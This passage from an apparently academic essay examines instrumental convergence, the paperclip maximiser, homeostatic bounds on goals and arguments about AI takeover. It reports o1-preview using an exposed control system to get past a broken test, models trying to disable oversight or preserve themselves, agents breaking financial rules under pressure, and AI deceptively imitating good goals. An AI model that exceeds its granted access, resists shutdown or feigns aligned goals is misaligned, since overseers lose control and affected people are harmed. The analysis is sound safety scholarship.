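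In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the condition that the agent must choose perfectly. They showed that the same kind of counting works for many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing the agent's goal can redirect it toward different outcomes.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorems count possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. If they reward a system for switching off when asked, they are aiming for one of the six rankings in which being off comes first. Whether they succeed depends on how training works, which the theorems don't describe. "Power" is also a broad term here. It means having many outcomes within reach, so a robot that avoids falling down a well keeps power in this sense without taking anything from anyone.

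In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper he published in 2024 as *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are selected at random, and uses decision theory to work out which choices they would favour. He finds that such an agent leans toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving its desires, and toward choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources, and concludes that the tendencies he does find support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

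The paperclip maximiser wants as many metal paperclips as possible, so more metal is always better. But a randomly chosen desire needn't be about quantity. An agent might want the world's metal to be in bridges, or in many other arrangements, and for most of these it would have no use for a stockpile. Gallow's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that resources are useful for nearly *every* goal. It is much less reassuring about agents that want as much as possible of something, and those are the agents to worry about if Yudkowsky is right about what companies want to build.

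Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that Gallow mostly considers single decisions, whereas the danger comes from agents that collect resources now to use later. They add that his shorter treatment of sequences of decisions doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. This seems right, because his finding about keeping choices open is close to Turner's. But having more choices is very different from taking over the world, and the argument needs a reason to expect a takeover.

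### How much power is enough?

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges the same premise on different grounds. The claim that an agent should seek power because power promotes its goals depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some alternative would. The result then depends heavily on which alternative is chosen. Taking all the metal promotes paperclips compared with doing nothing, but so does using ten units. Sharadin considers two accounts of promotion and holds that both undermine the argument's frightening conclusion.

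As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his case, extreme power doesn't generally promote a goal better than moderate power does. One could add that a specialised method may work better than power, and that trying to disempower humanity could have serious downsides. They reply that for a sufficiently superior machine, disempowering humanity would be easy and the benefits very large. They also note that an agent can use several means at once, just as people may need water above all to stay alive but look after their health in other ways too.

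The metal example supports each side under different conditions. If the goal is open-ended and the chance of success is above 0.099, trying to take everything beats taking a little, and Sharadin's doubt about extreme power doesn't apply. If the goal is modest or the chance is smaller, he is right. So how much power it makes sense to seek depends on the goal, the odds and the alternatives. The reply that a superior machine could easily take everything restates the premise about capability without giving any further reason to believe it.

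### Would the machine keep its goal?

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't lose interest in making paperclips, which makes it more alarming. An agent that wants X won't choose to become one that wants Y if it expects the change to make X less likely. He limited this argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal. He allowed that it need not apply to people, because they have competing drives that vary with their state.

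*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require even such a machine to preserve its goal. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is supposed to need only means-rationality, because it is meant to apply to agents whatever their goals. But an agent fails at means-rationality only if it has a goal and doesn't take the means that the goal requires.

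Suppose a machine makes paperclips until noon, then gives up that goal and makes staples instead. On this view, it never failed to take the necessary means to the goal it had at the time. Saying that it should have stuck with paperclips would be a judgment about its ends.

The obvious reply is that just before noon, when the machine decides whether to change its goal, it still wants paperclips. If it changes its goal by pressing a button, then pressing the button is an action, and by Yudkowsky's definition the machine picks whichever action it expects to lead to more paperclips. So it doesn't press it. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that the dispute is only about the word "goal". In the commenter's view, the agents to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused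 a pill that made him want to kill.

Southan and colleagues may be right that means-rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. But the paperclip argument doesn't need that requirement if the machine simply fits Yudkowsky's definition. Their point is more relevant to goals that change without any decision, for instance through further training or a fault, which the definition doesn't rule out. Even then, a change from paperclips to staples would make people no safer, because the machine could still use the metal in their bridges.

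### Would it be a maximiser at all?

Every calculation in the metal example assumes an agent that compares plans by a single number. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the objection that a trained system may be nothing like this. In one common kind of training, a system learns which actions tend to bring a reward in which situations. It might end up with a collection of competing habits set off by different situations. A factory robot could have a habit of collecting scrap and another of stopping when a supervisor speaks, without having any preference about how many paperclips there should be.

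They answer that this kind of training can also produce a system that plans, since planning is a very flexible way to solve problems, and that a planner will notice when power is useful. Even a system with nothing but habits might seek power, because training keeps the habits that work. These are good reasons to think an AI could be dangerous without being a perfect maximiser, but they don't restore the original conclusion. Plan B beat Plan A because nothing except paperclips counted. A planner that also had a strong habit of leaving other people's property alone might well choose Plan A.

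Some evidence comes from real systems. Yudkowsky describes how OpenAI tested its 2024 model o1-preview on a computer security exercise that required it to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky compares this with the chess program Stockfish, whose general search for winning moves leads it to defend every pawn without anything like human passion.

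Stockfish considers only moves on the board, so it will never try to get hold of a faster computer. The o1 model, by contrast, went outside the exercise its designers had planned and gained access that nobody had meant to give it, because this helped with its task. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, but the task was limited and assigned, and retrieving the text completed it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list other cases in which models tried to switch off oversight or preserve themselves, and caution that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what it computes. The cases are evidence that present systems sometimes seek useful means without having a body that needs anything, but not that any of these systems has a goal it could never finish.

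## How bodily needs keep goals in bounds

A hungry cat will wait an hour beside a mousehole, but once it has eaten, it loses interest and goes to sleep. A paperclip maximiser never reaches a point where it has enough paperclips. If bodily needs such as hunger keep human goals within bounds, a machine without a body would lack an important safeguard, unless engineers could copy it.

Bodily needs switch off once they are met because most of the quantities that keep an animal alive can be too high as well as too low. A body temperature five degrees above normal is as dangerous to a person as one five degrees below. Homeostasis keeps such a quantity near a target value, called the set point. A cold animal has a reason to find shelter, but loses that reason as it warms up.

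### Reward as relief from a need

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a mathematical model. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal discovers by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, but not why food is a reward. Older theories of homeostasis explain why a hungry animal wants food, but not how it learns a complicated way of getting it. The model combines the two by defining reward as movement toward the set points.

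Their model describes the body as a list of quantities, such as glucose and temperature. If h<sub>i</sub> is the present level of one quantity and h<sub>i</sub>* is its set point, the animal's drive is

$$D = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

Drive measures the total distance from all the set points, and the numbers n and m determine how the distances combine. The reward for eating something is the drive before the meal minus the drive after it.

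In the simplest case, the animal regulates one quantity with a set point of 10, and the drive is the square of the distance from that set point (n = 2 and m = 1). The table gives the value of two units of food to the animal at three levels of this quantity.

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food has high value for a hungry animal, little value for one that is nearly full, and negative value for one that has reached its set point. The model doesn't need a separate rule against overeating, because eating past the set point moves the animal away from it again.

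An animal like this is also cautious. At level 4, two units of food are worth 20 and four are worth 32, which is less than twice as much. An even chance of four units or nothing is therefore worth only 16, so the animal prefers two units for certain. The paperclip maximiser valued its ten-thousandth clip as much as its first, so it gambled on taking all the world's metal.

Needs can also limit each other. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, this happens when n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, for example, the rewards in the table stay the same, but an animal with two needs behaves differently. Suppose it is 2 units short of food and has all the water it needs. Eating those 2 units gives a reward of 4. If it is also 6 units short of water, the same meal gives a reward of only about 0.2, while drinking 2 units of water gives nearly 20, so it drinks first. This fits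 experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

The model also requires the agent to discount the future, counting a reward for less the later it comes. Keramati and Gutkin prove that such an agent collects the most reward by keeping its discounted distance from the set points as small as possible. Without discounting, this is no longer true. An animal at level 4 that eats six units right away earns 36. If it first starves itself down to level 1, it loses 45 and then gains 81 by eating nine units, which also makes 36, so starving first is just as good. If a reward one step later counts for only 90% as much, starving first earns about 28, so the animal eats right away.

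### How needs fail to limit goals

An animal can't wait for digestion to find out what a food does for it, so it has to judge by taste and smell. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working and a yellow one replaced it. Animals that received water in the mouth soon started pecking the yellow key, and pecked less as their thirst eased. Animals that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach never started pecking it. In other tests, however, animals stopped seeking water after the same total amount, whichever way it reached them. It seems that animals learn how to get water from its taste, but stop seeking it based on the state of their bodies.

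This arrangement goes wrong when taste is misleading. Saccharine is sweet but has no calories, so an animal may keep wanting it although it does nothing for hunger. Addiction is a more serious failure, since a person may want a drug more and more while it damages her health. Some people hoard newspapers until they can't reach their own kitchens. A fox in a henhouse often kills far more hens than it can eat. These people and animals all have bodies, so having a body isn't enough to keep goals in bounds.

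The body also has no set point for money. A rich woman may eat and sleep as much as anyone else and still want to be richer, because money is a means to almost anything she might want later, not a state of her body. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) distinguish bodily ends, which have a target, from instrumental goods, which don't. People usually value an extra dollar less as they get richer, but its value to them seldom falls below zero. According to the paperclip argument, a machine would accumulate instrumental goods of this kind.

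Foresight can also make a bounded need open-ended. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a signal each day before injecting them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals became warmer than normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Similarly, a squirrel prepares for winter by burying more nuts in autumn than it can eat at the time. If it could plan for a thousand winters, and cared about the last as much as the first, it would have a use for every nut in the forest, even if it never wanted more than one meal at a time. Short lives and impatience partly protect animals from this, but a machine might not have those limits.

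### Emotion as a guide to choice

Most human decisions aren't about food or warmth, but Damasio thinks the body guides those too, through emotion. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could discuss a problem sensibly. But he couldn't keep a job, lost his savings in a bad business venture, and seemed to feel very little about any of it. Another of Damasio's patients spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for an appointment, then readily accepted the date Damasio suggested.

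Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. As *Unconscious knowledge* describes it, the brain stores associations between situations and the bodily changes that went with them, and reactivates these associations when a similar situation arises. A woman who once lost money to a charming salesman may feel uneasy when she meets another, before she knows why. The hypothesis gives a central role to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that was damaged in Damasio's patients.

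Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task. A player turns over cards from four decks, and each card brings a win and sometimes a loss. Decks A and B pay $100 a card, but their losses are so large that ten cards leave the player $250 worse off. Decks C and D pay only $50 a card, but their losses are smaller, and ten cards leave her $250 better off. Healthy players tried all the decks at first and gradually moved to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B. Healthy players also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and Bechara and colleagues reported that the sweating started before the players could explain what was wrong with the deck.

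Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this last claim in 2004. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, they thought the original questions about what players knew and felt were too vague to show how much players had worked out, so they asked players to rate every deck, give reasons, and estimate its average result. They argued that players could learn enough early in the game to choose well without relying on an unconscious emotional signal.

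*Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013) supports them. Players' choices improved after they knew which decks were good, but the improvement didn't follow any difference in how much they sweated before good and bad decks. The task also requires players to abandon a preference that was correct at first, because decks A and B are better until their losses begin. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people when the losses came early. The patients may therefore have had trouble changing their minds rather than receiving signals from their bodies.

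*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion "rather overwhelming". Damasio wrote that when a squirrel sees a cat, it is "jolted by the body state" and runs without weighing its options. The review argues that the brain has already evaluated the cat before the body reacts, so there is little reason to send the decision through the body. Damasio's theory also allows for a shortcut, the "as-if body loop", in which the brain reproduces the effect of a bodily change without the change itself. *Unconscious knowledge* reports that, under the theory, the brain should use this shortcut more often than not.

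Both sides can therefore use Damasio's patients as evidence. Defenders of embodiment can point out that Elliot made ruinous decisions despite his high intelligence, so whatever he had lost was important to a sensible life. Defenders of the pure intelligence picture can answer that he lost brain tissue while his body stayed intact. He kept the abilities that intelligence tests measure, which suggests that these can work without normal emotion. And if the brain can replace a bodily signal with an imitation, a program might do the same. Elliot also became bad at pursuing any goal for long, rather than becoming a single-minded optimiser, so his case illustrates the risk of a machine that can't decide but offers very little evidence about one that never stops pursuing a goal.

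### Machines that can be hurt

In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed that engineers build robots with needs. Designers usually try to make robots tough and keep them out of danger. Man and Damasio suggested using soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a tear or a burn and would have to keep itself within the limits of survival. They expected a robot whose survival was at risk to cope better with unfamiliar situations.

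Copying a need doesn't require soft materials, though. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the homeostatic definition of reward to artificial agents and treats processes inside the body as part of the agents' environment, so the body can be a few variables in a program. If the arithmetic of set points keeps a goal in bounds, a machine can use it without a biological body.

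A vulnerable robot might destroy itself before it learned what was dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point, moved one unit at a time, and did not know which direction was better. Since every step away was punishing, it tended to turn back, and in a million steps it was never more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents that took 1,500 steps each, the farthest any got was 61 units. This is better than AIXI, which becomes more confident that a danger is unreal each time it survives it. But the simulated agent got a small warning at every step, while a robot walking toward a cliff would feel no discomfort until the last step.

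More worryingly, needs are moderate only when they are easy to satisfy. Suppose a care robot's battery has a set point of 100, and its drive to recharge is the square of the distance from that point. At a charge of 90, ten more units reduce the drive by 100. At a charge of 20, they reduce it by 1,500, so the robot might unplug a patient's ventilator to reach the socket. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, a robot with a need to survive would also protect itself for its own sake, which could make it harder to switch off.

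### Plan C

An engineer can also bound a machine's goal without giving it anything like a body. In the metal example, capping the score at 1,000 clips was enough to make the machine choose plan A, which has a 0.99 chance of making 1,000 clips from its own metal, over plan B, which tries to take all 100 units.

However, a very capable machine might find plan C. The machine would make 1,000 clips from its own ten units of metal, then take the other 90 units, including those in bridges and ambulances, to build fences around the clips and machines to recount them. This would raise the chance that there are 1,000 good clips to 0.9999.

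| Plan | Expected score, capped at 1,000 clips | Score with a set point of 90 units left over |
|---|---|---|
| A | 990 | 990 |
| C | 999.9 | 909.9 |

With the cap alone, the machine prefers plan C. Taking the metal gains it only 9.9 clips, but nothing else counts. The cap limits how many clips the machine wants, but not how certain it wants to be that it has them. Plan C would be worse than plan A if taking the metal gave people more than a 1% chance of destroying the clips, so a capped goal is dangerous only if people can do little to resist the machine.

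People sometimes behave like this too. A woman may go back to check that she locked her front door, but by the third time she is cold and late for lunch. She stops because checking again is more trouble than it is worth and her other needs have become more urgent. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep checking for hours despite those needs. Designers could make the machine stop as most people do by giving it a penalty for effort, just as resource-rational thinking takes the effort of thought into account. A total penalty of more than 9.9 clips for guarding and recounting would make it choose plan A.

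Another approach is satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for accepting the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficer that accepts any plan worth at least 950 clips has no reason to prefer C to A or to reject C, so it picks whichever it thinks of first. It might even build a paperclip maximiser, since that would also produce 1,000 clips.

The last column of the table adds a second target, leaving 90 units of metal over, and subtracts one clip for each unit above or below it. Plan A leaves exactly 90 units and loses nothing. Plan C leaves none and loses 90 clips, so the machine goes back to plan A. A penalty of 0.12 clips per unit would have been enough, because the capped machine can gain at most ten clips. The uncapped machine needed a penalty of 101 because it stood to gain 9,000. This is a strong argument for bounded goals, because they make it much easier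 for a restriction to work even if its designers set the penalty far too low.

But the set point protects only what the designers listed. They listed metal, so the machine could still use people's timber or drinking water to guard its clips. It could also melt down the ambulances, as long as the right amount of metal remained. And if people mined five more units, the machine would have a reason to get rid of the extra metal. Requiring at least 90 units to be left would solve this last problem but not the others.

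Hundreds of millions of years of evolution have shaped what an animal regulates, yet this still covers only what the animal and its offspring need. A fox's set points make it stop eating, but they don't include the welfare of the hens. Bodily needs can therefore prevent an endless appetite without making an agent considerate of anyone else.

### Language models with a set point

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models could keep to a bounded goal. They had two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, play four simple text games. Each model played each game ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step, the model received the current numbers and the rewards for its last action, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

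In the first game, the model harvested potatoes that grew back faster if it left more of them in the ground. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many, though it never used up the crop. GPT-4o mini took too few. In one run, it harvested two, three and four potatoes in rotation for dozens of steps, even though the crop stayed at its maximum of 20.

The second game gave each model a single bodily level to keep near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model could raise the level but not lower it, so when the level was too high, the model had to add nothing and wait. Both models largely succeeded, so they could evidently keep a level near a target without having a body.

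They did much worse in the third game, which had two such levels, each with a target of 100. The levels were independent and the supply was unlimited, so the model only had to play two copies of the second game at once. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for seven steps, then added five units to the second level when it was already too high. From step 31 it added 15, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325. It finished 10,978 units above the target. In another run it played well for about 40 steps but finished 227 units too high. In a third, the second level was 48 units too high by step 62. The model sensibly waited while the level fell to 31, then started adding five units at a time.

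The fourth game had no targets. At each step, the model could divide up to ten units between two stores. An extra unit brought less reward the more a store already held, so the best policy was to keep the stores about equal. Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at the start of one run, but from step 11 it put all ten into the first store every time. It ended with 1,076 units in one store and 154 in the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their play considerably, but in one run GPT-4o mini still put everything into one store from step 6 on.

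It is unclear how often this happened, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish extracts from individual runs but no overall scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, since the failures start at different steps and can affect either objective. That is a good reason not to average, but they could still have counted the failures. They report that some runs went well to the end and that models usually didn't recover after going wrong. In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, Pihlakas (2025) writes that models "occasionally flip" into this behaviour and that he still plans to measure how often and how soon they do so.

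Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to a paperclip maximiser. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that the models' underlying mechanisms seem biased toward a single, unbounded objective. In the February 2026 revision, they more cautiously present the results as evidence about behaviour rather than mechanisms. They suggest that training often adds different kinds of reward together in fixed proportions, so that a lot of one can make up for having none of another. They also suggest that a model may start copying its own recent answers instead of following its instructions.

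Copying explains the most dramatic run better than maximising does. The supply was unlimited and the model could choose any whole number, so a system maximising the second level could have taken a billion units at once. Choosing 15, 20 and 25 looks much more like continuing a series. The model wasn't pursuing reward either, because Pihlakas notes that it ignored the rewards when they became negative. It also kept the first level near its target to the end, which a maximiser with one goal would have had no reason to do. Pihlakas suggests testing the copying explanation by hiding the earlier steps. A model needs only the current levels to choose correctly, so if the failures disappeared along with the history, copying would be the likely cause.

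These games are very different from the decisions that people worry about. Both models date from 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may also have encouraged the models to treat more as better. A coding agent could solve the third game with one line of code that added whatever was missing, and that line would work as well on the hundredth step as on the first. An animal's body likewise regulates its blood sugar automatically, whereas these models had only an instruction at the start of a growing text. The failures are therefore a reason to build a set point into the machinery that controls a system's actions rather than rely on describing it in words.

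### Needs, feeling and interests

Damasio and the neuroscientist Anil Seth think that only a living thing can have needs that are felt. Damasio thinks a creature senses through its feelings how well its body is managing to stay alive. Seth similarly argues that emotions and moods come from the brain's constant predictions about the state of the body, which it makes in order to control that state. If they are right, a program with a variable labelled "glucose" doesn't feel hunger, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Nothing can go well or badly for such a program, so it has no interests, and switching it off doesn't wrong it. Man and Damasio's robots might come closer to having interests because they could be physically damaged, but protecting itself from damage would not make a robot alive in the way that a cell is.

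Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. If pain is a state that damage causes, that takes over a creature's attention and makes it protect itself, a machine with a state like that would be in pain, even if it had no metabolism. Functionalists think simulating a feeling is more like simulating a calculation, which gives a real answer, than simulating a storm, which makes nothing wet. They needn't say that a thermostat feels pain, because pain does much more than compare a number with a target. But nobody knows how much more is required, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine has it. If functionalists are right, engineers who set out to build robots that are vulnerable to damage might unintentionally build robots that feel pain, and would then owe them some protection from it.

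## Whether intelligence would temper a narrow goal

Engineers have to build a set point or a penalty into a machine. If Mitchell's objection to the paperclip story is right, a superintelligent machine might need neither, because it would know better than to sacrifice everything to one goal. Mitchell also has in mind an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent climate control system has the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Any adult would see that nobody wanted this, and it seems strange that a machine could outwit all of humanity and not see it.

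The objection has four steps:

1. In people, reasoning forms one integrated system with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense.
2. No general intelligence could have the reasoning without the rest.
3. A superintelligent machine would therefore have common sense and social judgement too.
4. Such a machine would understand what people meant, and would moderate its goal accordingly.

Mitchell gives evidence for the claim about people. She is more cautious about other minds, and writes only that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating "pure rationality" from emotions and cultural biases. She leaves the conclusion about moderation implicit. In her 2021 paper, she complains that Bostrom's and Russell's machines seem to lack basic common sense, but she doesn't explain what a machine with common sense would do differently. The objection is incomplete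 without that explanation, because a machine that had common sense but kept its goal would be no safer.

### Understanding a wish and sharing it

The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. A swindler may understand what a widow hopes to do with her savings, and this helps him take them. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could know that its programmers would be horrified by its actions, and use that knowledge to predict when they would try to switch it off.

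Whether the reply works depends on the machine's goal. Suppose a machine's goal is to do what the mayor wants, and he asks it to end traffic jams. If it closes every road, it has misunderstood him, and more intelligence would correct the mistake. Now suppose training has instead given the machine the goal of keeping the number of cars on the road low. It would understand what the mayor wants and close the roads anyway. Mitchell's objection therefore works against stories in which a brilliant machine takes an order too literally. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story, in which nobody asks for paperclips. Russell's stated worry is also that people might give a machine the wrong objective, not that it might misread the right one.

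Researchers who discussed Mitchell's paper online made a similar point. One found it plausible that AI systems will have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and common sense, but objected that sociopaths have all of these and nobody would want a sociopath with superhuman intelligence. Sociopaths arguably lack some emotions, such as guilt, so a defender of Mitchell could say that their minds aren't fully integrated. But many tyrants have had ordinary emotions, including love for their children. Another comment was that emotions might make a powerful machine more dangerous, which seems right for emotions like anger and pride.

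Bostrom argues that a machine might lack the helpful emotions. People care about loyalty, fairness and reputation because they belong to a social species, but an artificial mind needn't care about them at all. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this as an answer to anyone who thinks AI is sure to behave morally, but argues that writers on AI risk are wrong to infer from it that a hostile machine is likely.

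### From people to all minds

Mitchell's argument depends mostly on the step from saying that reasoning, emotion and a sense of self are integrated in people to saying that they are inseparable in any mind. She quotes the neuroscientist Don Tucker: "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition." Like her other evidence about brains, this describes only one design. To reach a conclusion about machines, she would need to show that reasoning can't work without emotion or a sense of self in any system. As one online commenter on her paper observed, the evidence suggests at most that a mind without a body would be harder for people to build.

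Damasio's patients lost much of their emotion but not their measured intelligence. Since emotion can fail while intelligence remains, even in people, the two aren't inseparable in the sense the objection requires.

"Integrated" can also be meant in a weak sense. Mitchell cites the view that human concepts are multimodal, meaning that they combine several senses, and that thought cannot be separated from perception, action and emotion. Another reader replied that programs already combine pictures with text, and that programs trained by trial and error perceive and act. If that is enough integration, machines have had it for years without developing any concern for people.

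In 2021 Mitchell wrote that no one yet knew how to give machines the common sense that infants have about space, time, objects and other people. Language models have since acquired a great deal of ordinary knowledge about what people want. Any of the leading models can explain why the mayor wouldn't like an empty city. This is some support for Mitchell, since the most general machines built so far have much of the common sense that the paperclip story left out. But the same models don't sleep, and with a calculator program they can do the fast, exact arithmetic that Hofstadter doubted a thinking computer would manage. Only some human traits seem to come with general intelligence, so the one that matters here, concern for others, has to be examined separately.

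Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has a better argument that machines might acquire human values. Yudkowsky had warned that these values are fragile. If a designer left out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, the machine's ideal future might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies that faces are fragile in this sense too, because a face without a nose looks terrible. Yet programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might omit the dislike of boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might omit the nose. A machine that learned values from many examples would be more likely to get all of them slightly wrong.

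This explains where a machine's moderation would come from, which Mitchell's argument doesn't. But on this account the moderation comes from training on human examples rather than from intelligence, so it gives no reassurance about an intelligent machine trained differently. A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that nobody can photograph a value. A machine has to infer values from what people do, and people often act badly or by mistake. Grace mentions a worse possibility, that training might produce a system with different goals that imitates the right ones until it is free to act. Its values could be arbitrarily far from ours, however well it imitated them.

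### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument for AI catastrophe can be faulted without settling what machines will care about. They reduce it to two premises: that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They find that losing control requires *general* intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. The conclusion follows only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, and they argue that at least one premise is then false.

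They think a generally intelligent being can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing, so a machine with this ability could ask whether paperclips matter. If a machine lacked it and was limited to the problem in front of it, it is less obvious that people would lose control of the machine.

The weak point in Müller and Cannon's objection is the step from being able to question a goal to giving it up. A football supporter can admit that nothing important depends on the result and still be miserable when her team loses. A machine that could outwit governments would have to understand ethics well enough to predict what people would do, so it could certainly consider whether paperclips matter. But it might judge the question by the only standard it had, the number of paperclips. "Intelligence" can therefore mean general intelligence in both premises, as long as reflection alone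 doesn't change what an agent ultimately wants. Some philosophers deny this, because they think anyone who fully understood a moral reason would be moved by it. So Müller and Cannon have found an assumption the argument depends on, but haven't shown that it is false.

Müller and Cannon accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they don't conclude that AI is safe.

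Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics", a term she borrows from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He complained in 1976 that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then credited the programs with understanding and goals. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and trying to convince people that it did the same job. The warning applies to anyone who assumes that a chess program's "goal" of winning works like a human ambition. It also applies to Mitchell's own objection, because a machine's "common sense" may not restrain it as a person's does if it is only a store of accurate answers about daily life.

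### The price of conquest

Grace also gives a reason to expect moderation from a machine that cares about no one. She writes that she would like some good romance, and that taking over the universe would probably help if it took no effort or resources. But it would take so much of both that she never considers it. She calls it "entirely laughable" as a step toward almost any human goal. People who fear AI must think that conquest is much easier for a machine. Grace agrees that it probably is, but asks whether it is so much easier that an absurd plan becomes the best one nearly every time.

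The answer depends on numbers that nobody has. In the metal example, the paperclip maximiser tried to take all 100 units whenever its chance of success was above 0.099. If the fight used up 60 of those units, success would bring 4,000 clips instead of 10,000, and the machine would need a chance of about 0.25 to prefer fighting to making 990 clips peacefully. Losing units in the fight makes the machine more cautious, but a strong enough machine with an open-ended goal would still attack. Romance is a poor model for such a machine, because a person needs only so much of it. Grace's argument works best for limited goals. In her example, a player who cares most about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the time gathering resources to become a better player.

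Grace also doubts that useful machines will be maximisers. A thermostat pushes a room toward 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A perfect maximiser with the same goal would rebuild the house, fund research and perhaps found a mining empire to pay for it. Other systems could fall between the two, usually bringing about some result without seizing every chance to do so. A household robot that follows a huge number of rules for different situations would be one example. If maximisers tend to cause expensive trouble, buyers will prefer something milder, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's claim that companies want systems with open-ended goals. But buyers mostly avoid trouble that affects them, and Grace accepts that they would probably still buy systems that pursued goals harder than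 is good for everyone else.

Conquest is difficult partly because people owe their power more to one another than to their individual brains. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person would therefore be unlikely to invent weapons that beat everyone else's. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover by a single system. It is a weaker reason to doubt a takeover by a million copies of one, which could divide up the work as a society does, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems would coordinate better than people.

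Her last argument replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, have more power than any individual, and seek profit in ways that don't match what people value. The risk argument implies that they should have ruined the world, but they haven't. One explanation she considers is that the people in corporations restrain them. An accountant, for example, can refuse to falsify the books, so if companies give that job to an AI agent, it matters a good deal whether the agent would refuse too.

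### Agents under pressure

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested this with the Econ-SafeBench benchmark. They gave eight language models simulated jobs, such as managing investments, setting wages and selling on an online platform. Each of the 828 cases set a business objective against a rule that protected somebody, such as a minimum wage or a duty to disclose a fee. The models acted through software tools, so the researchers could check compliance with most of the rules by looking at what a model did instead of what it wrote. GLM-5 broke the rules in 8.5% of its actions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, in 40.6%, with the other six in between. These rates leave out cases where a model took no action.

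In some cases the user asked the model to break the rule, and in others a character such as a manager or client pressed for it. In the rest, the model had a performance objective and nobody suggested breaking the rule, but models still did so at rates from 10.1% to 29.5%. Six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to. The opposite happened with limits on the size of an investment. No model exceeded the limit when asked outright, but when given only a target for returns, two models exceeded it more than 90% of the time and two others more than 30%.

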